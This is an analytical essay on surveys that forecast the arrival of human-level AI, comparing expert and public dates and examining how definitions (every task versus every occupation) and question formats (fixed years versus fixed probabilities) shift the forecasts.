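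Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at UNSW Sydney, had already asked experts and non-experts identically worded questions for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017). He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, which refers to most human professions. Between 20 January and 5 February 2017, he collected answers from 200 authors at two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news. For a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, respondents chose a year from a list or answered "after 2100" or "never".

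| Median year for a | AI researchers | Robotics experts | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2035 | 2033 | 2026 |
| 50% chance | 2061 | 2065 | 2039 |
| 90% chance | 2109 | 2118 | 2060 |

Even with the same wording, the readers' 50% year was 22 years earlier than the AI researchers' and 26 years earlier than the robotics experts'. The gap is wider in the last row, but the experts' dates there are rough because the only option past 2100 was "after 2100".

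Walsh's readers were not a cross-section of the public. They had found the survey through an article about a program that had just beaten some of the world's best poker players, which may have led them to expect rapid progress. They had also chosen to take part, and 85% of them had a degree. The comparison shows that a gap can appear even when the definition is the same, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the gap for the whole population.

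The size of the gap also depends on which experts are chosen. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a median of 2040 for the same event a few years earlier, so Walsh would have found almost no gap at the 50% mark if he had compared his readers with them. He points out that the largest group in that survey, 72 of the 170 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, and he expected such people to be optimistic about building it.

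### Polls since ChatGPT

More recent pollsters have mostly asked about AI that matches human intelligence and left people to decide what that means. In May 2024, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reported a poll of Americans for the research company Public First. Respondents were asked when an AI, whether a program or a robot, was "likely to be first developed that is as smart as a human". Fifty-five percent expected such an AI by the end of the 2030s. The figure had been 56% a year earlier, so it barely changed despite the new AI products released in between.

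This result is the share of people whose most likely date falls before 2040, not a median probability or a 50% year. If people's most likely dates are close to their 50% years, the public's median 50% year was in the 2030s or earlier.

But 28% of respondents said that an AI as smart as a human had already arrived. If they are part of the 55%, only 27% of Americans expected it to arrive between then and the end of the 2030s, which is fewer than four in ten of the people who didn't think it was already here. The 55% figure therefore combines two different opinions, one about the systems of 2024 and one about future systems.

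The earliest dates come from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, a poll of Americans by the Sentience Institute, a non-profit research organisation. In the 2023 results, published in *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, the median respondent expected artificial general intelligence in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. The institute deliberately left these terms undefined and relied on people's own understanding of them, to get a baseline for later surveys.

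It is hard to know what respondents meant by these answers. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that is far more capable than any human, so it should take longer to build than human-level AI, unless human-level AI leads to it almost at once. Some respondents may have believed that it would, but it seems more likely that many didn't distinguish between three unfamiliar terms for impressive AI. The Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* also describes Americans as expecting sentient AI, meaning AI that can feel things, within the same two to five years.

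People gave later dates when Dupont and colleagues asked about a stricter standard, an AI at least ten times as intelligent as a human. Far fewer said that it already existed, and somewhat more said that it never would. Around half the public expected to see one by the 2040s. Respondents could evidently tell a higher standard from a lower one when the question spelled out the difference.

### Why are the public's dates so early?

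A loose idea of "human-level" explains part of it. Someone who has watched a chatbot write a good letter can reasonably say it is as smart as a person, and the 28% who thought such AI existed in 2024 may have had something like this in mind. Low standards can't be the only explanation, because over 40% of respondents to the same poll thought an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human, which no definition of HLMI requires.

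The 2018 survey is harder to explain this way, because its respondents did get a definition. But the definition's only example was asking the questions a travel agent would ask, which sounds much easier than performing surgery or repairing a roof. People who skimmed the definition and remembered the example may have estimated when a capable digital assistant would arrive.

The public expects at least one AI milestone later than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when an AI would succeed at least 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public's median answer was 2037, seven years later than the experts'. The public's earlier dates on other questions may depend on broad wording about intelligence, which lets people supply their own standard. But this is one question about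 one kind of work, and most people know little about how long software tasks take.

Walsh favoured another explanation, that people outside the field didn't know which problems AI had yet to overcome, such as handling physical objects, common-sense reasoning and understanding language. Dupont and colleagues also found that most people know little about how AI works. Only 32% of Americans were confident they could explain how modern AI models work, and people tended to think models were good at maths and bad at sounding sympathetic. Dupont and colleagues considered this view almost the reverse of the truth for the language models of 2024.

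These mistakes don't all lead to early dates. Someone who thinks that a chatbot can't sound sympathetic has underestimated it and should, if anything, expect human-level AI later. Technical education also made little difference to the forecasts for 2028 in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, where people with computing or engineering degrees gave an average of 48%, against 55% for everyone else. But this is a weak test of whether knowledge of AI's obstacles matters, because a civil engineering degree, for example, doesn't cover why robots struggle to fold laundry.

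Before asking about HLMI, Walsh's survey had respondents mark which of 70 occupations they thought automation would put at risk within two decades. The non-expert readers marked 36.5 on average, the AI researchers 31.1 and the robotics experts 29.0. The readers were more willing to believe that machines could take over a job, as Walsh's explanation predicts, but the difference was only five to eight jobs. The readers' median was 37, the same number that a small group of economists and machine-learning researchers had marked in an earlier study of the same occupations.

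The researchers' 50% year has since moved towards the dates the public had already given, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. Even if the public's dates were too early because people didn't know the obstacles, knowing them may have led researchers to give dates that were too late. But the public may not have foreseen the progress that changed the researchers' minds. In 2018 Americans gave roughly even odds to a list of large events happening within ten years, and people who do that will be right about some of the events even if they know little about them.

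## Does a less demanding definition bring the date closer?

A less demanding definition should bring the date closer, and it does when the same people give dates for several versions of the event. At AI conferences in 2018, the median survey respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could do 90% of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99% of them within 50 years. But the effect disappears in the main comparison between groups that each saw only one definition, where researchers given the easier definition put a 50% chance on arrival by 2060, and those given the harder one by 2058.

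### What consistency requires

Machines that can do every task can also do nine tenths of them, so the nine-tenths milestone can't come later than the every-task one. Call the easier event *E* and the harder event *H*. If *H* can't happen without *E*, then a consistent forecaster must accept, for every year *t*, that

P(*E* by *t*) ≥ P(*H* by *t*)

The forecaster's curve for *E* therefore never falls below the curve for *H*, so it reaches 50% in the same year or earlier. A group's median 50% year for *E* is also the same as or earlier than its median for *H*, provided everyone in the group is consistent and answers both questions.

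A forecaster is inconsistent only if they expect the less demanding milestone to arrive after the more demanding one. Someone who expects a single breakthrough to give machines all human abilities at once can reasonably name the same year for both, while someone who expects robots to struggle with plumbing long after software has mastered office work will name years that are decades apart.

Many pairs of definitions can't be ranked by difficulty, because each is stricter than the other in some respect. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the definition of AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus is hard to meet because it includes robotics, but it doesn't require work on long projects or new scientific ideas. The definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey requires AI to beat a professional at the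 90th percentile, but leaves out physical work. A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect AI to meet either definition before or after machines beat the median paid worker at 90% of all tasks.

The two definitions that Zhang and colleagues used in 2019 are very nearly nested, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers would almost certainly beat the median paid worker at over 90% of economically relevant tasks. They are not fully nested because only the every-task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

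That instruction alone could produce a small reversal. A respondent might think that, barring disaster, the harder event has a 50% chance of happening by 2060 and the easier one 54%. If they also see a 10% chance of a disaster that would prevent both, they should answer 50% for the harder event and about 49% (0.9 × 54%) for the easier one.

### One definition for each group

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues gave the easier definition to new respondents, who had published at the 2018 meetings of NeurIPS and ICML. The new group's forecast is based on answers from 289 people. The team also wrote to all 352 respondents from the 2016 survey and gave them the every-task definition again. It could match new answers to old ones for 49 of them.

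The team also recalculated the 2016 forecast with its own method of combining answers, which moved the 50% year from the published 2061 to 2058. These surveys allow three comparisons, but the definition is not the only difference in any of them.

| Comparison | 50% years | Survey year | People | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New respondents in 2019 and all respondents in 2016 | 2060 and 2058 | different | different | different |
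| Recontacted respondents in 2019 and the same people in 2016 | 2076 and 2062 | different | same | same |
| New and recontacted respondents, both in 2019 | 2060 and 2076 | same | different | different |

In the first comparison, the easier definition has the later date. Its date is also later at every step from a 10% chance to a 90% chance, but never by more than three years. Counted from the year of each survey, the two forecasts are almost identical, at 41 years for the easier definition and 42 for the harder one.

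Zhang and colleagues used two randomisation tests to check whether the gap could be due to chance. These tests shuffle respondents between the surveys and count how often a gap at least as large appears. In both tests, one appeared around 60% of the time or more. The easier wording may still have had an effect. If researchers had become more pessimistic between 2016 and 2019, that change could have cancelled it out.

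The recontacted researchers' answers give some reason to think so. Between the two surveys, the year by which they saw a 50% chance of meeting the same every-task definition moved 14 years later. If the whole field had moved that far, its every-task forecast would have been about 2072 by 2019, and the easier definition would have brought the date 12 years closer.

That 14-year shift is weak evidence, though. Zhang and colleagues found that it wasn't statistically significant, and it seems to come from 22 of the 49 people. Those 22 had estimated probabilities for set years, and their median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The other 27 had named years for set probabilities, and their median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, which puts the date slightly earlier.

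The larger ESPAI surveys don't show such a shift either. With the every-task definition, the researchers' combined forecast was 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. The simplest assumption is that it stayed about the same between those surveys, although it could have moved much later by 2019 and then back. If it did stay the same, the every-task forecast in 2019 would have been about 2060, the same date that researchers gave for the easier definition.

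In the third comparison, which holds the survey year fixed, there is a 16-year gap in the expected direction. But the recontacted people had already given slightly later dates than the 2016 respondents as a whole when they first answered. Also, only 14% of the people who replied when recontacted had taken their first degree in Asia, compared with 39% of the new respondents, and researchers educated there tend to expect HLMI earlier. Some of the gap must come from these differences between the two groups, and with only 49 people in one group, we can't tell how much comes from the definition.

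### Several thresholds for the same people

In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked each person about several thresholds, which avoided the problem of comparing different groups. In the summer of 2018 they approached randomly chosen people at two large AI conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at a joint conference on human-level AI in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete replies, 45 of them from people at the Prague conference.

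The survey defined human tasks as all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. It asked when AI could feasibly do 50%, 90% or 99% of them at least as well as a typical human, with no condition about cost. In three of the questions, different AI systems could share the tasks between them. In the other two, a single broadly capable system had to be able to do them all. The median answers, in years from 2018, were:

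| What AI can do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, many systems | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, many systems | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, one system | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, many systems | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, one system | 30 | 50 | 100 |

For many systems, the 50% year is 2028 for half of the tasks, 2043 for 90% and 2068 for 99%. Going from 90% to 99% takes 25 years, as long as it takes to reach 90%. The respondents evidently expected a small set of tasks to remain hard to automate for a long time.

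Requiring a single system matters less, adding seven and a half years at the 90% threshold and nothing at the 99% threshold. Perhaps respondents thought that by the time AI could do nearly everything, some general system would exist anyway.

This is a better test of the definition than the comparisons in the 2019 survey, because the same people answered in the same sitting and format, and they compared AI with the same kind of human. Only the share of tasks or the number of systems changed. This test doesn't measure the effect of a cost requirement or of comparing AI with a paid professional.

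Respondents also directly estimated the share of tasks AI could do. Their median estimates were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. If the share grows in a straight line between the last two figures, AI reaches half of the tasks after seven and a half years, not far from the ten years in the table. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how the share would grow.

The order of the questions may have widened the gaps, however. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about 50% of tasks first, then 90%, then 99%, on three successive pages. A person who has just written "25 years" for 90% can see that the answer for 99% should be higher, and being asked about several thresholds suggests that the threshold matters. Because respondents could compare thresholds, the results don't show that someone who sees only one would give a different date because of it.

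A few people thought AI would never reach some of the thresholds. Gruetzemacher and colleagues counted any wait of more than 5,000 years as "never" and left it out of the numerical results. That removed 15 people from each of the 99% questions but only six from the question about many systems doing 90%. The medians probably understate the gap slightly, because more of the latest answers were removed from the harder questions.

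The average wait for a 50% chance was 61 years for one system that can do 90% of tasks and 65 years for the many-systems version. These averages look inconsistent, because one such system would also meet the many-systems version, so it can't come first. A few extreme answers can produce this, especially because the exclusions differed between questions. For example, someone who answered "4,000 years" for many systems and "6,000 years" for one would raise the many-systems average but be excluded from the one-system average. The medians are in the right order, and the reversed averages don't prove that any individual was inconsistent.

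The two published accounts of the survey differ on one figure. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2020) gives the same median waits as the earlier account for a 50% chance, 25 and 50 years. But for a 10% chance of AI doing 99% of tasks, its abstract gives 15 years, while the earlier table gives 25 or 30. The earlier table gives 15 years for one system doing 90% of tasks, so the abstract may have used that number by mistake. The discrepancy doesn't affect the 50% dates.

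### Why do the two surveys disagree?

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubled the predicted wait in 2018. The two definitions in the 2019 survey differ by at least as much, because "every task" is stricter than 99% and the harder definition also has a cost requirement. If the wait had doubled again, the effect should have been easy to see.

A rough calculation shows why. Zhang and colleagues also compared the two question formats among their 289 new respondents, using the logarithm of each person's wait. On that scale, the estimated difference between the formats had a standard error of 0.195, which measures how far chance could throw the estimate off. By the usual standards, a survey has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 standard errors. If one version of a question multiplies the wait by *r*, the number of respondents needed, divided evenly between the two versions, is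 about

*n* = 289 × (2.8 × 0.195 / ln *r*)²

For a doubling, *r* is 2 and *n* is about 180. The comparison between 2016 and 2019 had several hundred respondents, so a small sample doesn't explain why it found nothing.

Opinion is also unlikely to have changed enough between surveys to hide a doubling of the wait. The easier definition had a wait of 41 years in 2019, so a doubling would give the harder one a wait of about 82 years, with a 50% year of 2101. The every-task forecast would then have had to move from 2058 in 2016 to 2101 in 2019, and back to 2060 in 2022. Even the recontacted researchers, who had become more pessimistic, gave 2076.

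People who see only one definition probably don't pay much attention to its exact threshold. They may take both "almost all tasks" and "every task" as descriptions of human-level AI, and give the date they already had in mind for that. Some may also have read "every task" loosely, since few people go through a list of all human work before answering.

Another result from 2019 fits this explanation. Zhang and colleagues also asked the new respondents when AI would reach narrower milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, and found no significant correlation between those dates and their HLMI dates. If researchers don't work out their HLMI date from the tasks HLMI includes, removing a tenth of the tasks may not change the date.

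The surveys also differ in ways that can move dates as much as the definition does. On their most similar question, about 90% of paid tasks, the 50% year was 2043 in the 2018 survey and 2060 in the 2019 survey. The 2019 wording was slightly more demanding, because AI had to beat the median paid worker and not just equal a typical human. But the 2018 survey also used only the question format that tends to produce earlier dates, and over a quarter of its respondents came from the conference on human-level AI, where people gave earlier dates.

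Comparing dates across surveys can put the less demanding milestone later. The conference respondents gave 2068 for AI that does 99% of tasks as well as a typical human, while the researchers in the 2016 ESPAI survey gave 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply. One person could not consistently hold both views, but these dates come from two different groups, whose members could each be consistent.

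### The missing experiment

None of these surveys randomly assigned people to an easier or a harder definition of human-level AI, and no published experiment seems to have done so. ESPAI selected questions at random, so it could easily have included such a test, but its first round used the same definition of HLMI throughout, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. Some respondents were asked about all occupations instead of all tasks, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues regard those two events as logically equivalent, so the split doesn't test the effect of a lower standard.

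More recent work hasn't established how many years a particular change of wording shifts the forecast. In their 2026 review, Sarma and colleagues conclude that differing definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement about AGI dates. They point out that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often still disagree strongly. That is a good reason to think that agreeing on a definition wouldn't produce agreement on a date.

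The Forecasting Research Institute reports results for only one definition of AGI in its 2026 survey, so its forecasts can't be compared across definitions. Its summary of the results also describes that definition in two ways. The main text requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, while a footnote refers to "the top human performance", a higher standard.

The missing experiment would survey one group of researchers in a single month. Half of them, chosen at random, would see the 2019 definition, and the rest would see the same text with "over 90% of tasks" changed to "every task". The question format and the assumption about scientific progress would be identical, so any difference beyond chance would come from the threshold. Further versions could separately add the cost requirement or change which humans the machine is compared with.

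On a second page, each person would see the other definition and give a date for that too. If the two halves gave the same dates on the first page but different dates on the second, that would confirm that researchers give dates consistent with the order of the two events when they notice it, but that when they see only one definition, its wording has little influence on their answer.

By the formula above, the first page would need about 1,700 respondents to detect a modest effect, such as the difference between waits of 40 and 50 years. The 2023 round of ESPAI collected 1,714 answers to its HLMI question, enough to test one change of wording. Testing three changes with the same precision would take four groups and about 3,500 people, more than the 2,778 who took part in the whole round. If the effect were as large as the difference between 40 and 60 years, about 1,050 people would be enough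 for all four groups.

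## Why do "all tasks" and "all occupations" get dates decades apart?

Every round of ESPAI has included an experiment on wording, though none has compared an easier definition of HLMI with a harder one. AI Impacts randomly assigns some respondents the question about HLMI, which covers every task, and others the question about FAOL, which covers every occupation. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. In all four rounds, the forecast for occupations has been at least 56 years later than the forecast for tasks.

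| Round | 50% year, every task | 50% year, every occupation | Gap in years | Wait for tasks | Wait for occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 | 45 years | 120 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 38 years | 142 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 24 years | 93 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 | 18 years | 74 years |

The 2024 dates come from Portfolio, which reported on AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the other dates come from Grace and colleagues. For 2016, Grace and colleagues give a wait of 120 years for FAOL in their abstract but 122 years in their main text, which would make the date 2138.

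The gap in years between the two forecasts has roughly halved since 2022, but the wait for occupations has kept growing relative to the wait for tasks. It was 2.7 times as long in 2016, 3.7 times in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024.

The occupation date is also much less stable. Between 2016 and 2022 it moved 28 years later, while the task date moved one year earlier. The occupation date then moved 48 years earlier in fourteen months. One reason is that the average curve for occupations is very flat around the 50% mark. When Adamczewski recomputed the 2023 curves by the original method, the occupation curve reached 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% in 2843. On a curve that flat, lowering everyone's probabilities by a few points could delay the 50% year by a decade or more. The evidence that the gap exists is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its size in any one round.

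### The dates are in the wrong order

An occupation is made up of tasks. A nurse, for example, takes blood, updates records, calms frightened patients and notices when someone is getting worse. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can do all of these, along with the tasks in every other job. FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and a consistent forecaster must give FAOL at least as high a probability as HLMI of arriving by any given year.

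FAOL could even come well before HLMI. A robot nurse might be clumsy with bandages but so good at everything else, and so cheap, that it does the job better overall. It would count towards FAOL, but HLMI would not arrive until machines were also better at bandaging.

Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they do not know what causes it. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 round were still unsure of the cause. Each person answered only one of the two questions, so the gap does not show that any individual was inconsistent. But random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the difference must come from something in the questions.

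### The gap in the original answers

The published dates come from curves that researchers fitted to people's answers and then averaged, so the gap could in principle be a product of the arithmetic. Adamczewski also lists the answers as respondents typed them in 2023. These are the medians:

| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
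| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

The gap appears in the raw answers, before any curve fitting. The median respondent gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task within 40 years, but only a 10% chance of doing every occupation within 50. The different time limits in the last row can't explain this, since the answers already differ at 10 and 20 years, and the people who named years themselves saw no time limits.

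Adamczewski also found that the probabilities people gave for occupations in 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near zero and another near 100%, while the probabilities for tasks never split so sharply. The date of 2116 therefore matches few people's views. It mostly comes from combining the answers of researchers who were almost sure that machines would be able to do every job by the end of the century with the answers of those who were almost sure they wouldn't.

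### Four jobs and the last job

The people asked about FAOL first forecast when machines will be able to take over four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Next, they think of an existing occupation that they expect to be among the last to become automatable, and give dates for that. They reach the question about all occupations only after answering these.

The question about the last job practically sets a minimum for the next answer, because someone who has just written that machines won't be able to replace a priest for 150 years can hardly give 50 years for all occupations. AI Impacts doesn't ask the HLMI group to name the hardest task, so its members can give a date without thinking of a particularly hard task.

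But respondents already give late dates before they get to the last job. In 2016, Grace and colleagues broke the occupation forecasts down by where respondents had taken their first degree. The table gives the number of years from 2016 to a 50% chance of automation.

| Occupation | Europe | North America | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
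| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All occupations | 131 | 169 | 104 |

Researchers educated in North America forecast that machines would take 74 years to be able to do every task, but 124 years to be able to do the single job of AI researcher. Researchers educated in Asia forecast 30 and 109 years. Both pairs of forecasts are inconsistent, because AI research consists of tasks and so can't come later than every task. The Asian group's forecasts also put AI researcher five years after all occupations, which include that job. This five-year gap could easily be an accident of averaging, because there were so few people in each region.

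The table is also evidence against simple anchoring, in which people stay close to the numbers they have just given. Respondents forecast that machines would be able to drive trucks in about a decade, so anchoring on that number would make their date for all occupations earlier.

A more promising explanation is an effect psychologists call unpacking. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler showed that people tend to judge an event more likely when its description lists particular ways it could happen. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans applied the idea to planning in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate* (2004), and found that people expected jobs such as holiday shopping to take longer if they first listed the steps.

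FAOL requires machines to be able to do every occupation, so each difficult job that comes to mind is another reason it might not have happened yet, whereas "every task" brings no particular obstacle to mind. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that researchers' HLMI dates did not correlate significantly with their dates for narrower milestones. Unpacking therefore predicts later dates for FAOL than for HLMI, but experiments on shopping can't show whether the effect is strong enough to make the wait four times as long.

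People may also find obstacles more easily in work they know well. Of the four jobs, these respondents knew AI researcher best, and they gave it by far the latest date. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports a loose parallel from a survey by the AI company Anthropic. In that survey, 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. These views are compatible, since a system could make a great discovery in chemistry and still be unable to do a roofer's work, but the contrast suggests that people can expect a great deal of AI in general and much less of it in their own jobs.

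### Is an occupation more than its tasks?

Concrete examples don't always produce very late dates. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the 2023 survey's forecasts were 22 years for proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal and 27 years for solving a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. These tasks are specific and extremely hard, yet their forecasts are close to the 24 years for HLMI. The comparison with the 2016 forecasts for the job of AI researcher is rough, because opinion changed between the surveys, but it suggests that asking about a whole job affects the date, as does naming something difficult.

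Respondents may think a job includes things that a list of tasks would leave out. A surgeon has to decide whether to operate at all, change the plan halfway through and answer for the result. On a strict reading, deciding and replanning are also tasks, so HLMI covers them. But AI researchers often use "task" to mean a short exercise with a clear goal and a score. Someone using the word that way could expect machines to beat people at every such exercise by 2047, but to remain unable to run an operating theatre for decades afterwards.

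That would make the two dates compatible, because the respondents would have been thinking of two different events. It might also explain why the answers about occupations form two clusters. Some respondents may have treated FAOL as another name for HLMI, while others took it to require much more. But the clusters could equally come from disagreement about whether machines will ever be able to do the hardest jobs.

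Both definitions tell respondents to ignore aspects of the work for which being human is an advantage in itself, as with jury service. This may be harder for occupations than for tasks. Respondents can easily leave jury service off a list of tasks, but they may struggle to imagine a priest's or a therapist's job without the parts that depend on being human. If they kept those parts in, they would give very late dates for the last jobs to be automated.

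### Assuming that science continues

Only the question about high-level machine intelligence includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption, so respondents asked about full automation of labor may have given later dates to allow for disasters.

This can explain only a small part of the gap. By Adamczewski's recalculation of the 2023 results, the average probability for all occupations was 20% in 2051, when the probability for all tasks was already above 50%. Suppose that the two groups had the same expectations about technology, and that the only difference was the chance *d* of a disaster that prevents FAOL by then. We would need

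(1 − *d*) × 50% ≤ 20%

so *d* would have to be at least 60%. It's hard to believe that AI researchers on average saw a 60% chance of such a disaster within 28 years.

A 10% chance is easier to believe. The curve for tasks would then have to reach about 56% for the discounted probability to be 50%. The curve climbs from 50% in 2047 to 80% in 2110, and at that average rate it would take about twelve years to reach 56%, which leaves 57 of the 69 years unexplained.

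### The deployment misreading

In the summary of a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues write that FAOL "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If that were right, it would explain the later date, because employers take time to buy machines and reorganise work around them.

But the FAOL question, like the HLMI one, is about feasibility, not adoption. A government planner who relied on the RAND summary could take the unexplained gap between the dates to mean that researchers expect capable machines in 2047 and then about seventy years of gradual adoption, although the researchers were not asked how long adoption would take.

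Survey respondents could easily have confused whether machines could do a job with whether employers would adopt them. Grace and colleagues describe the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) as one that "emphasized consequences for employment". A respondent who is thinking about employment may imagine surgeons out of work instead of a machine that could operate if a hospital wanted one. Some of the gap could therefore be an adoption delay that respondents added despite being told to consider only feasibility.

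Even so, adoption time probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The RAND report estimates that American factories took up to 40 years to adopt electricity, and a delay that long would cover a little over half of the 2023 gap.

### Which date gets quoted

Grace and colleagues give both dates in their abstract, but people who cite the dates mostly give only one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that reported at least one of the two forecasts. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. This is a small sample of scholarly writing, but some press coverage has the same emphasis. VentureBeat, for example, put the forecast for tasks in its headline and explained both questions further down.

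The science news site IFLScience quoted a statement that the expected date of human-level performance had moved 13 to 48 years closer, depending on the wording of the question. The date moved 13 years for tasks and 48 years for occupations. Readers can learn from this that the wording affects how far the forecast moved, but not that it also determines whether the forecast date falls in the middle of this century or early in the next.

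Quoting only the date for tasks makes researchers seem to have a settled expectation of 2047. This omits the 2116 date that other researchers, chosen at random from the same pool, gave when asked about jobs. That date is important to readers who are interested in AI because of its effect on employment.

A sceptic who quoted only 2116 would mislead people just as badly, because the same forecast gives a 10% chance that machines will be able to do every occupation by 2037, early enough to matter to most people now working. Adamczewski would pool the two sets of answers into one forecast, partly to stop readers from choosing whichever date suits them. But until someone explains the gap, it seems more informative to print both dates with the wording that produced them.

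### How to find the cause

AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers from 2023, so anyone can check how many people gave the same date for all occupations as for the last job they had named. If most did, they were probably reusing their earlier answer. But this wouldn't show what date they would have given without the earlier questions.

That would take a new survey, with respondents randomly assigned to one of five versions:

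- HLMI, worded as it is now.
- FAOL with no questions about jobs before it, and with the assumption that science continues.
- FAOL with no questions about jobs before it, and without that assumption.
- FAOL as it is now, after the four jobs and the last job.
- HLMI after four named tasks and a question about which task will be last.

Each step in the list from the HLMI question to the current FAOL question changes one thing. If the gap appears as soon as "task" becomes "occupation", people see a job as more than its tasks, or they are adding time for adoption. If it appears only when the questions about particular jobs come first, those questions cause it. The final version tests unpacking directly, because if unpacking explains the gap, that version should make the HLMI date later too.

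After giving a date, respondents could say whether they had imagined machines able to do the work or machines already doing it. They could then see the other definition and revise their answer if they wished. Anyone who still gave occupations a later date would need to name something a job requires that doesn't count as a task.

The survey would need about 1,800 respondents, fewer than the nearly 2,500 people who answered one question or the other in 2023. By the formula used earlier for comparing definitions, detecting a wait one and a half times as long takes about 260 people per version. Answers about occupations vary more, which raises the number to roughly 360 for each of the five versions.

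## Does it matter whether the question fixes the year or the probability?

It matters a great deal for HLMI. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, researchers all read the same definition of HLMI but were randomly assigned one of two question formats. Those who named years for set probabilities collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while those who gave probabilities for set years collectively gave it a 50% chance by 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

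### One curve, two questions

The questionnaire for the 2022 round (AI Impacts, 2022) has both versions. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the question is "How many years until you expect" a 10%, a 50% and a 90% probability of HLMI existing. In the fixed-years framing, the question is how likely HLMI is to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years.

Suppose a researcher called Dana thinks HLMI has a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 25% within 20 years, 50% within 40 years and 90% within 100 years. If the question fixes the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90%, she answers 10, 40 and 100 years. If it fixes the years at 10, 20 and 40, she answers 10%, 25% and 50%. Both sets of answers give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years.

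If everyone answered like Dana, two large random groups asked in different formats would give nearly the same 50% year. In 2023, Grace and colleagues collected 875 answers to the HLMI question with fixed probabilities and 837 with fixed years. Each person saw only one format throughout the survey, so nobody could notice a conflict between the two.

The gap is already there in the medians that Adamczewski lists, before any curve fitting. Joining the fixed-probabilities medians (5, 20 and 50 years) with straight lines makes them roughly comparable with the fixed-years ones:

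| Chance of HLMI within | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | about 23% | 10% |
| 20 years | 50% | 30% |
| 40 years | about 77% | 50% |

The fixed-years group's forecasts reached a 10% chance after 10 years and a 50% chance after 40 years, twice as long as the 5 and 20 years forecast by the fixed-probabilities group.

### The same direction since 2016

In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found that whether a question fixed the year or the probability affected the answers to all their forecasting questions, as it had in their pilot studies. In their regression of individual HLMI forecasts, fixed probabilities were associated with earlier predicted arrival (*p* = 0.044). The coefficient, −0.341, can't safely be converted into a percentage because they rescaled the inputs first.

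Grace (2022) reported the day after the 2022 round closed that the effect had shown up again in the HLMI answers.

Zhang and colleagues found it in their 2019 survey as well, but they misstate its size. They ran a regression on the logarithm of each person's wait for a 50% chance of HLMI, and the coefficient for fixed probabilities was −0.570. Zhang and colleagues describe this as waits that were 57% shorter. But subtracting 0.570 from a logarithm multiplies the original number by

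*e*^(−0.570) ≈ 0.57

The waits were therefore about 43% shorter. Someone who would say 40 years when the question fixes the year would say about 23 when it fixes the probability. Reading the coefficient directly as a percentage would wrongly give 17 years. That reading works well only for small coefficients. A coefficient of −0.05, for example, means a wait 4.9% shorter.

The standard error was 0.195, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 17% to 61% shorter. The halving in 2023 falls inside that range.

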